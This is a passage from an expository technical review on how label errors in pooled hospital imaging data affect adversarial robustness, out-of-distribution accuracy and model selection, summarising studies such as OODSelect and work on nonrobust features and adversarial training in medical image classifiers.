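All these results assume that label errors are spread uniformly over the data. Uniform noise is close to the worst kind. Paleka and Sanyal compare it with the same number of errors placed wherever they do the most damage. Uniform noise causes at least half as much adversarial risk as this worst-case placement if the attacker may move each input twice as far and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. Uniform errors also fall in the densest regions of the data, where each one leaves many patients' cases open to attack.

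Label errors do much less harm when they are confined to rare cases. In a made-up example, half the patients belong to 10 common types and the other half to 10,000 rare types, and patients of the same type all lie within $r$ of each other. A training set of 2,000 contains 100 wrong labels. If the errors are spread uniformly over the training set, each common type has about 100 training cases, about five of them mislabelled, so nearly everyone in the common half is vulnerable. If all 100 errors fall on rare types, they affect at most 100 of the 10,000 rare types, which make up 0.5% of patients.

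Human mistakes seem to resemble the second case. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) that other researchers had relabelled by majority vote of three people. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. Paleka and Sanyal trained some networks until they fitted all these labels, and others until they fitted labels with uniform noise at the same rates. Uniform noise led to higher adversarial error on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

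To find out why, they looked at each image's memorisation score, which measures how much a network's performance on the image depends on having seen it in training. A high score indicates an unusual image. The images that people had mislabelled had higher scores than average, so the errors were concentrated among unusual images, as the explanation requires.

### What this suggests for pooled hospital labels

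None of these experiments used medical images or labels from several hospitals, so their relevance to pooled training is an inference. That relevance probably depends on where in the data the hospitals' labels conflict.

When hospitals use different thresholds, their labels conflict only on borderline images. In the earlier two-hospital example, 10% of images lay between the two thresholds. By hospital A's rule, half of these images have wrong labels, which is 5% of the pool. Suppose that a classifier can't tell from an image which hospital it came from, and take the borderline images as the region $C$, so that $\mu(C)=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$. The product $\mu(C)\,\eta$ is 0.05, the same as for uniform noise of 5%, so if $N$ is again 100, the theorem requires the same 158,000 samples. However, the guaranteed risk is 2.5% instead of 25%. The wrong labels also belong to patients on whom the two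 hospitals' doctors would disagree anyway. For a given number of wrong labels, a difference in threshold should therefore cause less adversarial vulnerability than random mistakes.

Labelling programs may do more harm than radiologists' mistakes. Whether a program misreads "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" depends on the wording of the report and hardly at all on the X-ray, so such errors can fall on ordinary healthy images, where the data are densest. For the network, these errors are much more like uniform noise than a radiologist's errors over faint shadows are.

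If the images do reveal their hospital, a network can follow both labelling rules without memorising any single case, and the theorem does not apply. But a perturbation that imitates the other hospital's signature could still switch the network to that hospital's rule. Compton and colleagues could identify the hospital from a square of 8 by 8 pixels, and a tiny perturbation might be enough to imitate such a faint signature.

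### Stopping early and training on perturbed images

The simplest way to avoid memorising label errors is to stop training before the network fits them. In Sanyal and colleagues' toy problem, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones by iteration 20, and adversarial examples were much rarer than at iteration 160, when it had fitted both. It is hard to know when to stop, because ordinary validation accuracy may barely change while the network memorises errors.

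*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tested a rule that stops training when a statistical measure of the network's behaviour peaks. The rule worked when few labels were wrong. When many were wrong, it failed, and established methods such as checking accuracy on noisy validation labels did better. The experiments used simple networks and artificial errors that depended only on the class. When errors depend on the image, the noise may contain patterns that a network can learn. A hospital's own labelling rule is such a pattern, and a network would probably learn it early, along with the signs of disease. Early stopping is therefore unlikely to remove systematic differences between hospitals.

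Adversarial training also reduces memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, then trained one network normally and another on adversarially perturbed images. The normally trained network fitted every label, while the other failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which were mislabelled.

The researchers take this as evidence that such training ignores label noise, but the numbers support a weaker claim. If they used all 60,000 training images, about 9,000 received random labels. A tenth of those would be right by chance, leaving about 8,100 wrong labels. Almost all the labels the network did not fit were wrong, but it still memorised about seven-eighths of the wrong labels.

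The method also reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit in the next table applies to the square root of the summed squared changes across the whole image.

| Perturbation limit in training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.25% | 99.98% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 97.23% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 86.03% |

Sanyal and colleagues trace part of this loss to rare cases. During training, a correctly labelled but unusual cat looks much like a mislabelled dog. Adversarial training tends to fit neither, so the network also misclassifies similar cats in the test set. In medicine, the most important cases may be unusual ones, such as the subtle fractures and untreated collapsed lungs that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found hidden under broad labels.

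A more selective method would reject wrong labels and keep the rare cases. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a penalty that discourages a network from fitting random labels. On ImageNet with 10% label noise, the penalty lowered training accuracy on the wrong labels while accuracy on the intact ones stayed high. Test accuracy peaked at a strong setting of the penalty. The network could still have become less accurate on rare cases, since they have little effect on average accuracy across intact labels.

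Finer labels may help with both problems. Sanyal and colleagues trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and summed its outputs within each broad class. This network had lower adversarial error at every perturbation size than one trained directly on the broad classes. Finer labels also improved robustness on a selection of ImageNet classes. The medical equivalent would be to train with separate labels for treated and untreated collapsed lungs, but someone would first have to reread the images.

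## Noisy labels and irrelevant features: when higher accuracy at home means lower accuracy elsewhere

Memorised label errors can make a network vulnerable to tiny perturbations even if every patient comes from the training hospitals. Under dataset shift, they can cause a different problem, which affects how developers choose between networks. Developers usually train several versions of a classifier and keep the one with the highest in-distribution accuracy, which is sensible if that version would also do best at other hospitals.

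### Accuracy on the line

Outside medicine, models that are more accurate on data from their own source are usually more accurate on data from elsewhere too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's in-distribution accuracy against its accuracy on data from a different source. For most pairs of sources, the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern now called accuracy on the line. The models generally lost accuracy on the new data but kept their ranking.

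The line is straightest on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the value below which a fraction $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so the scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation for models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on a newly collected set of similar photographs, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Simple methods and deep networks lay on the same line, and longer training or more data moved a model along it.

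One of the exceptions was Camelyon17, a collection of small image patches from breast cancer patients' tissue slides, where the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. Models with an in-distribution accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a hospital outside the training data. Strongly altering the training images reduced this spread but did not remove it.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that on Camelyon17 higher in-distribution accuracy can go with lower accuracy at a new hospital. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting points and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse at the new hospital. Because these versions differed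 little in in-distribution accuracy, the team also trained last layers that had to rely on different features. Over this wider range, accuracy at the new hospital rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then fell.

When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the reversal was no longer visible. Earlier studies may have missed it for that reason. The team found reversals of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

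All these comparisons are between models trained on the same data. The ranking of the COVID-19 classifiers also reversed at other hospitals, but they were trained on different images, some on COVIDx and others on the Henry Ford images.

### How wrong labels put weight on irrelevant features

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trace one kind of reversal to a combination of wrong labels that the model fits exactly and a large number of nuisance features. Nuisance features, such as the grain of an X-ray, have no bearing on the correct label.

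To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on such incidental details, and a linear example shows how their weights build up. Suppose the signal is +1 for diseased patients and −1 for healthy ones, with a weight of 1, and each patient also has 1,000 nuisance features that are +1 or −1 at random. For a diseased patient labelled healthy, the signal contributes 1 to the score, so the nuisance features must contribute −2 to bring the total to about −1. The smallest weights that do this are 0.002 in size, each with the opposite sign to the patient's value for that feature. With 25 wrong labels, each weight is the sum of 25 such contributions with random signs, so its typical size is $0.002\times\sqrt{25}=0.01$.

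These weights barely affect the scores of new patients from the same hospital. Those patients' nuisance features are random, so the 1,000 contributions mostly cancel and typically change the score by $0.01\times\sqrt{1000}\approx0.32$. The signal provides a margin of 1, so the model misclassifies fewer than one patient in 1,000.

### A new scanner, an attacker and random noise

The next table compares three ways of changing the nuisance features for a diseased patient with a score of 1. For simplicity, we assume every nuisance weight is exactly 0.01 in size.

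| Change to each nuisance feature | Change in the score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| A new scanner moves it by 0.5, always in the harmful direction | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 | −4 |
| An attacker moves it by at most 0.2 | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2 | −1 |
| Random noise moves it by +0.2 or −0.2, independently | 0.01 × 0.2 × √1,000 ≈ 0.06 | about 1 |

The change of scanner and the attack both flip the predicted label because each makes a thousand individually harmless changes that all push the score in the same direction. If the classifier had not memorised the labels, its nuisance weights would be zero and neither the scanner nor the attack would affect the prediction. Random noise of the same size as the attack has almost no effect on the score, as with the classifier that summed 50,176 pixels.

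But an attacker uses the weights to work out the harmful direction, whereas a scanner's effect need not be related to them. If the scanner moved each of the 1,000 features by 0.5 in directions unrelated to the weights, the score would typically change by only 0.16. To wipe out the margin of 1, the scanner would have to move at least 600 features in the harmful direction and the rest in the helpful one.

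The change a scanner makes to the features also has no size limit. If the weights were 0.004 in size, an attack of 0.2 per feature could change the score by at most 0.8, too little to change the label, while the harmful scanner would change the score by 2. Conversely, a successful attack does not show that any real scanner would cause the same error.

The scanner lowers every patient's score by 5, so diseased patients fall from 1 to −4 and healthy ones from −1 to −6. The model misses all the diseased patients but still ranks them above the healthy ones, so the AUC at the new hospital is unchanged and staff could repair the model by moving the threshold from 0 to −5. An attacker instead chooses a direction for each patient, lowering diseased scores to −1 and raising healthy ones to +1, and no threshold can correct that. In a deep network, a scanner's effect would vary between patients, so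 a new threshold would probably repair only part of the damage.

### The lower bound on errors after a shift

Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of the scanner case. They assume that a linear rule using only the signal features would classify every patient correctly, and that the shift changes only nuisance features. Let $K$ be the number of nuisance features to which the trained model gives any weight. The theorem has three conditions:

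- Every one of these $K$ weights is between $\tau$ and $M$ in size.
- The average shift works against the model. If $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ and $\nu_i$ its average shift, then $-\sum_i w_i\nu_i\ge\gamma\sum_i|w_i|$ for some positive $\gamma$.
- No patient whom the model calls diseased has a score $C$ above $\tau\gamma K$.

If the features shift independently of one another, with a spread of $\sigma$, the probability that such a patient's label flips is at least

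$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{K\,(\tau\gamma-C/K)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

In the scanner example, $K$ is 1,000, $\tau$ and $M$ are both 0.01, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 1. Even if each feature's shift varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.5, $\Gamma$ is 320, so a flip is practically certain. Because $K$ is in the numerator, the bound gets stronger as the model spreads weight over more nuisance features.

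The theorem takes the trained weights as given. A companion result covers one way of arriving at them, which is to choose the linear model with the smallest weights overall among all those that fit the training labels exactly. It shows that certain kinds of label noise then force at least one nuisance weight above a fixed size.

The second condition matters most. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a shift exactly at right angles to the weights is very unlikely and that a slight deviation from that angle is enough. It is not enough in the scanner example, where a shift in unrelated directions changes the score by 0.16 when the margin is 1.

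### More data in a simulation with 300 features

The researchers tested the theory on artificial data with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. They flipped 20% of the training labels and trained a logistic regression with a penalty that favours using few features. As they enlarged the training set, in-distribution accuracy rose, but accuracy after the shift fell. The model was using more nuisance features and giving them larger weights. With correct labels, both rose with more data. A stronger penalty raised accuracy on both kinds of data, but at every penalty strength, larger noisy training sets still gave lower accuracy after the shift.

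If the noise rate stays the same, more data brings more wrong labels, and the model must put some weight on nuisance features to fit each one. The decline could not continue indefinitely in this simulation, because nuisance features carry no information about the labels, so with 300 features and unlimited data the best nuisance weights are zero. A deep network has far more capacity to keep memorising wrong labels.

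The simulated shift was also much closer to an attack than to a change of scanner. It moved the average of each feature by 0.25 in the direction opposite to the sign of its trained weight. Further simulations varied the angle between the shift and this worst direction. With noisy labels, accuracies on the original and shifted data were inversely related at angles below 45 degrees, and the usual positive relation returned as the angle approached 90. In 300 dimensions, a random direction is typically within a few degrees of perpendicular to the worst one, so a shift unrelated to the weights would almost never produce the inverse relation.

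Shortcuts can provide the missing alignment, because they systematically push scores in the wrong direction at a hospital where their association with the disease is reversed.

### Coloured digits and satellite images

Sanyal and colleagues' image experiments include such shortcuts. In the first, networks had to tell digits below 5 from the rest. The researchers tied a digit's colour to its label in 35% of one group of training images and 70% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. They trained networks of different widths until each fitted every training label. With little label noise, the networks that were more accurate in-distribution were also more accurate on the test images, but with more noise they were less accurate there.

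The second experiment resembles a pooled medical dataset, with regions of the world in place of hospitals. The task was to name the object in a satellite image, out of five kinds. In 90% of the training images the region matched the object according to a fixed pairing, and the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. The out-of-distribution images came from later years and did not follow the artificial pairing. Across about 400 networks of five designs, the results were:

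| Training labels | Region tied to object | Network fits every label | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Yes | Yes | Inverse |
| Clean | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |
| Noisy | No | Yes | Almost none |

The reversal required both the noise and the shortcut, but noise alone made in-distribution accuracy useless for choosing a network. The third row is the most useful for developers. Its networks had stopped training early, had stronger weight penalties or were narrower, and among them higher in-distribution accuracy still went with higher accuracy elsewhere.

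These results show that the reversal can occur in deep networks under harsh conditions. The errors were random, and the noise rate of 50% was far above the 12.7% of wrong labels in the NIH images on which Bernhardt and colleagues simulated relabelling. When pooled hospitals follow different labelling rules, a network can partly predict the errors from the image, and nobody has repeated the experiment with errors of that kind.

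### OODSelect: searching for patients on whom better models do worse

A positive relation between accuracy at home and accuracy elsewhere over a whole test set can hide an inverse one in part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a method of searching for such parts that needs no information about the patients beyond their labels.

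1. Train a large and varied set of models on the same data and measure the in-distribution accuracy of each.
2. Run every model on every image from the new hospital and record which answers are right.
3. Choose how many images to select, $S$, and search for the $S$ images on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-distribution accuracy across models.
4. Measure the correlation on the selected images again, using models that played no part in the search.

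Trying every combination of images is impossible, so step 3 gives each image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to lower

$$\text{corr}(a,a_s)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

Here $a$ lists the models' in-distribution accuracies and $a_s$ lists their accuracies on the weighted images, both on the probit scale. The second term, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the number of selected images near $S$. A subset with a negative correlation may not exist.

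For chest X-rays, the team trained models on pooled data from CheXpert, NIH, PadChest and a Vietnamese collection, then tested them on MIMIC, which comes from a Boston hospital outside the pool. The models classified each X-ray by whether it showed any abnormal finding. For tissue slides, the team used Camelyon17 and tested on two hospitals separately. The table gives the ordinary correlation and, in the last column, the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and so is less sensitive to a few unusual ones.

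| New hospital | Models | Images | Correlation on the images | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston X-rays | 1,800 | All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| | | 50,000 selected (70%) | −0.83 | −0.87 |
| | | 55,000 selected (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 944 | All 129,838 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| | | 35,000 selected (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 944 | All 146,722 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
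| | | 60,000 selected (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |

The two measures agree on the X-rays but have opposite signs at hospital 5, so a minority of unusual models probably produced the negative figure there. The largest subset from that hospital with a clearly negative rank correlation has 15,000 patches, about a tenth of the total. Salaudeen and colleagues state that using ranks does not change their conclusions, which is true for the X-rays but not for this hospital.

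Outside medicine, the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower ranged from 6% of a set of sketches to nearly half of a set of online comments.

### What a subset of 77% means

MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from the researchers' own university department, reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at the second. That is easy to misread. The correlation concerns a model's average accuracy over the selected images, and the subset can contain many patients for whom the choice of model makes no difference. Consider two models and 10,000 invented test images:

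| Images | Weaker model correct | Better model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 easy ones | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 on which the better model does worse | 700 | 500 |
| 3,000 on which it does better | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| All 10,000 | 8,500 | 9,200 |

The first two rows together form a subset of 7,000 images, on which the better model gets 6,500 right and the other model gets 6,700. This subset is 70% of the test set, though the better model does worse on only 10% of the images. A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy falls. To know the harm to its patients, a hospital would need the drop in percentage points as well as the size of the subset.

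### Whether the search can manufacture the pattern

A search over enough images can produce a negative correlation by chance. Suppose each model's answer to each image is a coin toss, unrelated to the model's quality. For the X-rays, OODSelect uses 60% of the models, or 1,080, in its search. Across that many models, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and correctness on a single image would typically differ from zero by about 0.03. But a search could pick 10,000 images whose small correlations all happen to be negative, and the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and average accuracy on those images would then be about −0.92.

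The correlation in the coin-toss example would return to zero on new models. Salaudeen and colleagues' main control is therefore to report every result on models held out from the search, so this kind of chance cannot explain the −0.83 for the X-rays. A held-out model may still be similar to one used in the search, such as a different size of the same design, and make the same mistakes. When the team repeated the analysis with no network family in both groups, the negative correlations became weaker but did not disappear.

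They also compared the selected images with random subsets, which kept the strong positive correlation, and with the images that most models got wrong. If OODSelect merely found hard cases, the most misclassified images should show the same reversal. For the X-rays, their correlation was zero or moderately negative (down to −0.44) in small subsets and positive in large ones, so difficulty does not account for the result. The comparison does not separate OODSelect's choices from hard cases in this way at hospital 5, where the 2,500 most misclassified patches had a rank correlation of −0.74 and the 2,500 that OODSelect chose had one of 0.26.

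None of these controls rules out wrong labels in the test set. If an image has the wrong label, a model with 80% true accuracy agrees with that label about 20% of the time, and a model with 90% accuracy about 10% of the time. Better models therefore score worse on such images, and training new models does not change this. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022), which studied photographs one at a time, gives an example in which the label is ambiguous rather than wrong. A picture labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a football, and only the more accurate models recognise the ball and choose it instead.

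Classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy can do worse on some images. Kaplun and colleagues attribute some of these cases to label noise or ambiguity, but not all. They collected 1,000 photographs with few labelling errors on which classifiers' accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points as their ordinary accuracy rose by 20.

Label disagreements are a serious alternative explanation for the Boston X-ray results. The more closely a model fits the labelling habits of the four training collections, the more often it will disagree with Boston's labels where the habits differ. Salaudeen and colleagues report that better models did worse on patients with certain pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the tissue around it). Enlarged cardiomediastinum is also the finding on which a radiologist had agreed least with MIMIC's automatic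 labels. The images may also contain a shortcut. The search cannot separate the two causes, but having both hospitals label a sample of the selected images would.

The evidence about these patients is also indirect. In the selected subset, 68% of patients were labelled "Pleural Other", compared with 61% in the full Boston set, so these patients were somewhat over-represented in the subset. A direct test of whether better models do worse on them would measure the correlation on all patients with the condition, selected or not.

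Finally, the researchers showed that the pattern persists for held-out models, but they tested those models only on the same X-rays. This leaves open how to recognise a new patient who belongs to the group. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict, so the search did not pick arbitrary images each time. But a doctor would need a description of the group, and language models have given inconsistent results when used to write such descriptions, even for ordinary photographs.

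### The cost of the search and checks that need no labels

OODSelect requires hundreds of models and a label for every candidate image from the new hospital. On Camelyon17, it took about 610 models before adding another changed the overall correlation by less than 1%. Few hospitals could do this for a single purchase, so the method suits researchers who build public test sets. Salaudeen and colleagues have released the subsets they found. A hospital that has labelled images can directly measure the accuracy of the classifier it intends to use, though it would have to guess which groups of patients to examine.

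If the new hospital has no labels, a developer can still measure how often pairs of models agree on its images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when networks' accuracy on new data closely follows a linear trend against their in-distribution accuracy, the agreement rates of pairs of networks follow nearly the same line. The developer can then estimate accuracy at the new hospital from unlabelled images. When the relation between the accuracies is weak, the relation between the agreement rates is weak too, so a weak relation in agreement is a sign that the estimate may be unreliable.

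The warning would have been fairly weak in Boston, where the correlation over all the X-rays was 0.85. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy on new data, found that current methods fail on test sets whose subgroups involve a strong shortcut but work reasonably well on subgroups without one. They are therefore least reliable for the pools in which hospital and disease are most closely linked.

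## Medical image classifiers under small perturbations and under changed image quality

In a linear model, weights on irrelevant features can make the classifier vulnerable both to attacks and to some changes of scanner. If a single weakness caused both failures in real networks, a training method that removed it should protect against both. Adversarial training can test this because it reliably reduces errors under attack. Its effect on errors at new hospitals, or on degraded images, depends on which features the network uses and which of them change.

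### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

A nonrobust feature is a pattern that predicts the label but can be reversed by a tiny perturbation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, treat a feature as any function $g$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels $y$ of +1 for diseased and −1 for healthy, the feature is useful if

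$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,]>0,$$

and it is also nonrobust if an attacker can make the same average negative:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le r}\,y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]<0.$$

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Each pixel is on average 0.01 brighter than a fixed reference level in diseased patients and 0.01 darker in healthy ones, but varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference is too small to see in a single pixel, but the average over all the pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.002, so it separates the two groups with fewer than one error in a million. After scaling, the average's usefulness is 0.98. An attacker who darkens every pixel of a diseased image by 4/255, or about 0.016, and brightens every pixel of a healthy one by the same amount reduces the usefulness to −0.56.

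Other image changes may do this feature little harm. Blurring hardly affects the average, and random grain as strong as the original variation raises the error rate only to about 1 in 5,000. But a scanner that darkens every image by 0.02 would make the classifier classify nearly everyone as healthy. Being nonrobust therefore doesn't determine how a feature behaves when image quality changes.

A network gains little from relying on nuisance features unless it has wrong labels to memorise. But it tends to learn nonrobust features even from perfect labels, because they help to classify new patients.

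### Training a network on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else predicted the label:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class at random.
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the classifier assigns it to the target class.
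4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network on the perturbed images and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on unaltered images with their original labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, because a picture that still looks like a frog may have the label "truck". If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network would do no better on the test than the 10% expected by chance for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It classified 63.3% of the images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

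In a harsher version, the original class determined the target, so every frog, for instance, had truck as its target. The visible features then consistently indicated the wrong class, but the new networks still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet.

Memorised label errors cannot easily explain these results, because a perturbation that exploited one mislabelled training image would teach a new network about that image, not about trucks in general. But Ilyas and colleagues do not rule out other causes of adversarial vulnerability. They cite another researcher's perturbations, which fool a classifier but teach a new network nothing that generalises. Memorised errors and nonrobust features may therefore both contribute.

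"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a training set limited to the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good accuracy even under attack. Whether ordinary training produces a vulnerable network therefore depends largely on which patterns are in the data.

### Five medical tasks with and without nonrobust features

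*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeats the relabelling experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a set of small medical image collections. The tasks cover tissue patches, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound. The researchers used a 16-layer network and a perturbation limit of 4/255, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

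The networks trained only on nonrobust features beat chance on all five tasks. They scored 59.24% on the tissue patches of PathMNIST, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on the X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST, where chance is 50%.

The researchers then used adversarial training to discourage reliance on nonrobust features. Their version lowers the sum

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big),$$

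where $\delta$ is the worst perturbation the computer can find and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions for the original and perturbed images. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second penalises answers that change under attack. They set $\beta$, which controls the balance, to 5.

They tested all the networks on unaltered images, on images under attack, and on corrupted images. The corruptions included noise, blur, changed contrast and JPEG compression. These are the results for tissue patches and retinal scans:

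| Test images | PathMNIST, ordinary training | PathMNIST, adversarial training | OctMNIST, ordinary training | OctMNIST, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.55% | 76.08% | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% | 27.72% | 60.90% |
| Under attack | about 0% | 57.45% | about 0% | 59.00% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points on unaltered images and raised it by 21 to 33 points on corrupted ones. The researchers attribute ordinary networks' poor results on corrupted images to nonrobust features. Networks trained on nonrobust features alone usually showed a similar fall in accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation. But adversarial training also makes a network respond more smoothly to small changes in general, and that alone could help with noise and blur.

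PneumoniaMNIST was the exception, because adversarial training did not give the best accuracy on its corrupted X-rays. The network trained only on nonrobust features did well on these images but got almost everything wrong under attack. Its features must have survived the corruptions much as average brightness survives blurring, so a classifier can be extremely vulnerable to attack and still tolerate considerable loss of image quality.

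The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, about a fiftieth of the pixels in the commonly used 224-by-224 images. Fine details that matter for diagnosis may disappear at that size, and the drawbacks of adversarial training could differ on full-sized images. The researchers also didn't try adding corrupted images to ordinary training, which might have narrowed the gap.

More importantly for pooling, the corruptions were synthetic. They changed image quality but not the patients, the disease frequency or the labelling rules, all of which can differ in data from another hospital.

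### Adversarially trained networks at a new hospital

Two studies tested networks on real data from a different source than the training data, and neither found a benefit from adversarial training. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on 191,027 X-rays from CheXpert and tested them on 22,433 from NIH. The network with standard adversarial training had a lower AUC on the NIH X-rays than the ordinary network.

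They also tried a variant called dual batch normalisation. Many networks rescale their internal features using the average and spread within each training batch, and this variant keeps separate settings for perturbed and unperturbed images. It brought the AUC at NIH close to that of ordinary training but still did slightly worse for enlarged heart, oedema and atelectasis.

The variant produced more plausible explanations. Six radiologists rated maps of the pixels that most affected each network's output, from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). On X-rays, the variant's maps averaged 2.69 and the ordinary network's averaged 0.57. A network whose maps look more medical does not necessarily perform better at another hospital.

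Han and colleagues found that how much adversarial training reduces performance also depends on the amount of data. Standard adversarial training lowered AUC significantly on small collections of knee MRI and lung CT scans, but less on the full CheXpert collection. Pneumonia remained a problem, perhaps because only 2.4% of the CheXpert images show it. Pooling could therefore make adversarial training more practical by supplying more cases, particularly of rare findings.

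The second study gives clearer evidence that the two weaknesses can vary separately. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise types of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients in a public collection, then tested them on slides from 249 patients in Aachen. They compared ResNet, which combines neighbouring pixels layer by layer, with a transformer.

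| Network and training | AUC in Aachen | AUC in Aachen under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary | 0.960 | 0.429 |
| Transformer, ordinary | 0.958 | 0.827 |
| ResNet, adversarial | 0.954 | 0.932 |

The perturbation limit was 0.0015, while people began to notice changes to images attacked through the ResNet only at about 0.19. All three networks performed almost equally well at the new hospital, but their results under attack differed widely.

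An AUC of 0.960 in Aachen leaves little room for adversarial training to improve performance. The ordinary ResNet had more room to improve on a second task, subtyping stomach cancer in patients from Bern, where its AUC was 0.782, but adversarial training lowered this to 0.754. Under the strongest attack, the AUC fell to 0.000 for the ordinary network and 0.595 for the adversarially trained one.

### Why adversarial training can strengthen a shortcut

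Adversarial training can also make a network more dependent on shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) show this first for linear models in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. A simple classifier illustrates why. It adds a weighted true feature, which is +1 or −1, to a weighted shortcut that always agrees with it in training. The table compares three ways of producing the same output of +1 or −1, where $r$ is the attacker's limit.

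| Weight on true feature | Weight on shortcut | Values of shortcut | Largest change, limit on total perturbation | Largest change, limit on each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ±1 | $r$ | $r$ |
| ½ | ½ | ±1 | $0.71r$ | $r$ |
| 0 | ⅓ | ±3 | $0.33r$ | $0.33r$ |

If the attacker has a limited total perturbation, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, using both features is safer than using one because the attacker has to divide that total between them. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker can change both by the full amount, so adding the shortcut brings no protection. In either case, a shortcut with a larger range is safer to rely on because the same perturbation changes it by a smaller fraction of its range.

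For normally distributed data and a model that predicts a number, Moayeri and colleagues derive the exact loss under attack:

$$(1-c^2)\,\sigma^2+\big(c\,\sigma+r\,\|w\|_q\big)^2,\qquad c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error without an attack, and $\|w\|_q$ measures the size of the model's weights. This measure is the square root of the summed squared weights when the total perturbation is limited, and the sum of the weights' absolute values when the perturbation of each feature is limited. Without an attack, $r$ is zero, the loss is $\sigma^2$, and the best model ignores the shortcut. As $r$ grows, a model with smaller weights can have a lower loss even if its error without an attack is larger, and using a shortcut that correlates with the true features can make the weights smaller.

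They then examined 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet photographs, half with a limit on the total perturbation and half with a limit per pixel. A photograph's background is a natural shortcut because it is often correlated with the object. In one test, they compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds typical of their class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Nine of the ten networks with a total limit and five of the ten with a per-pixel limit lost more accuracy from the random backgrounds than ordinary networks did. One 50-layer network trained with a large total limit had a relative loss of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

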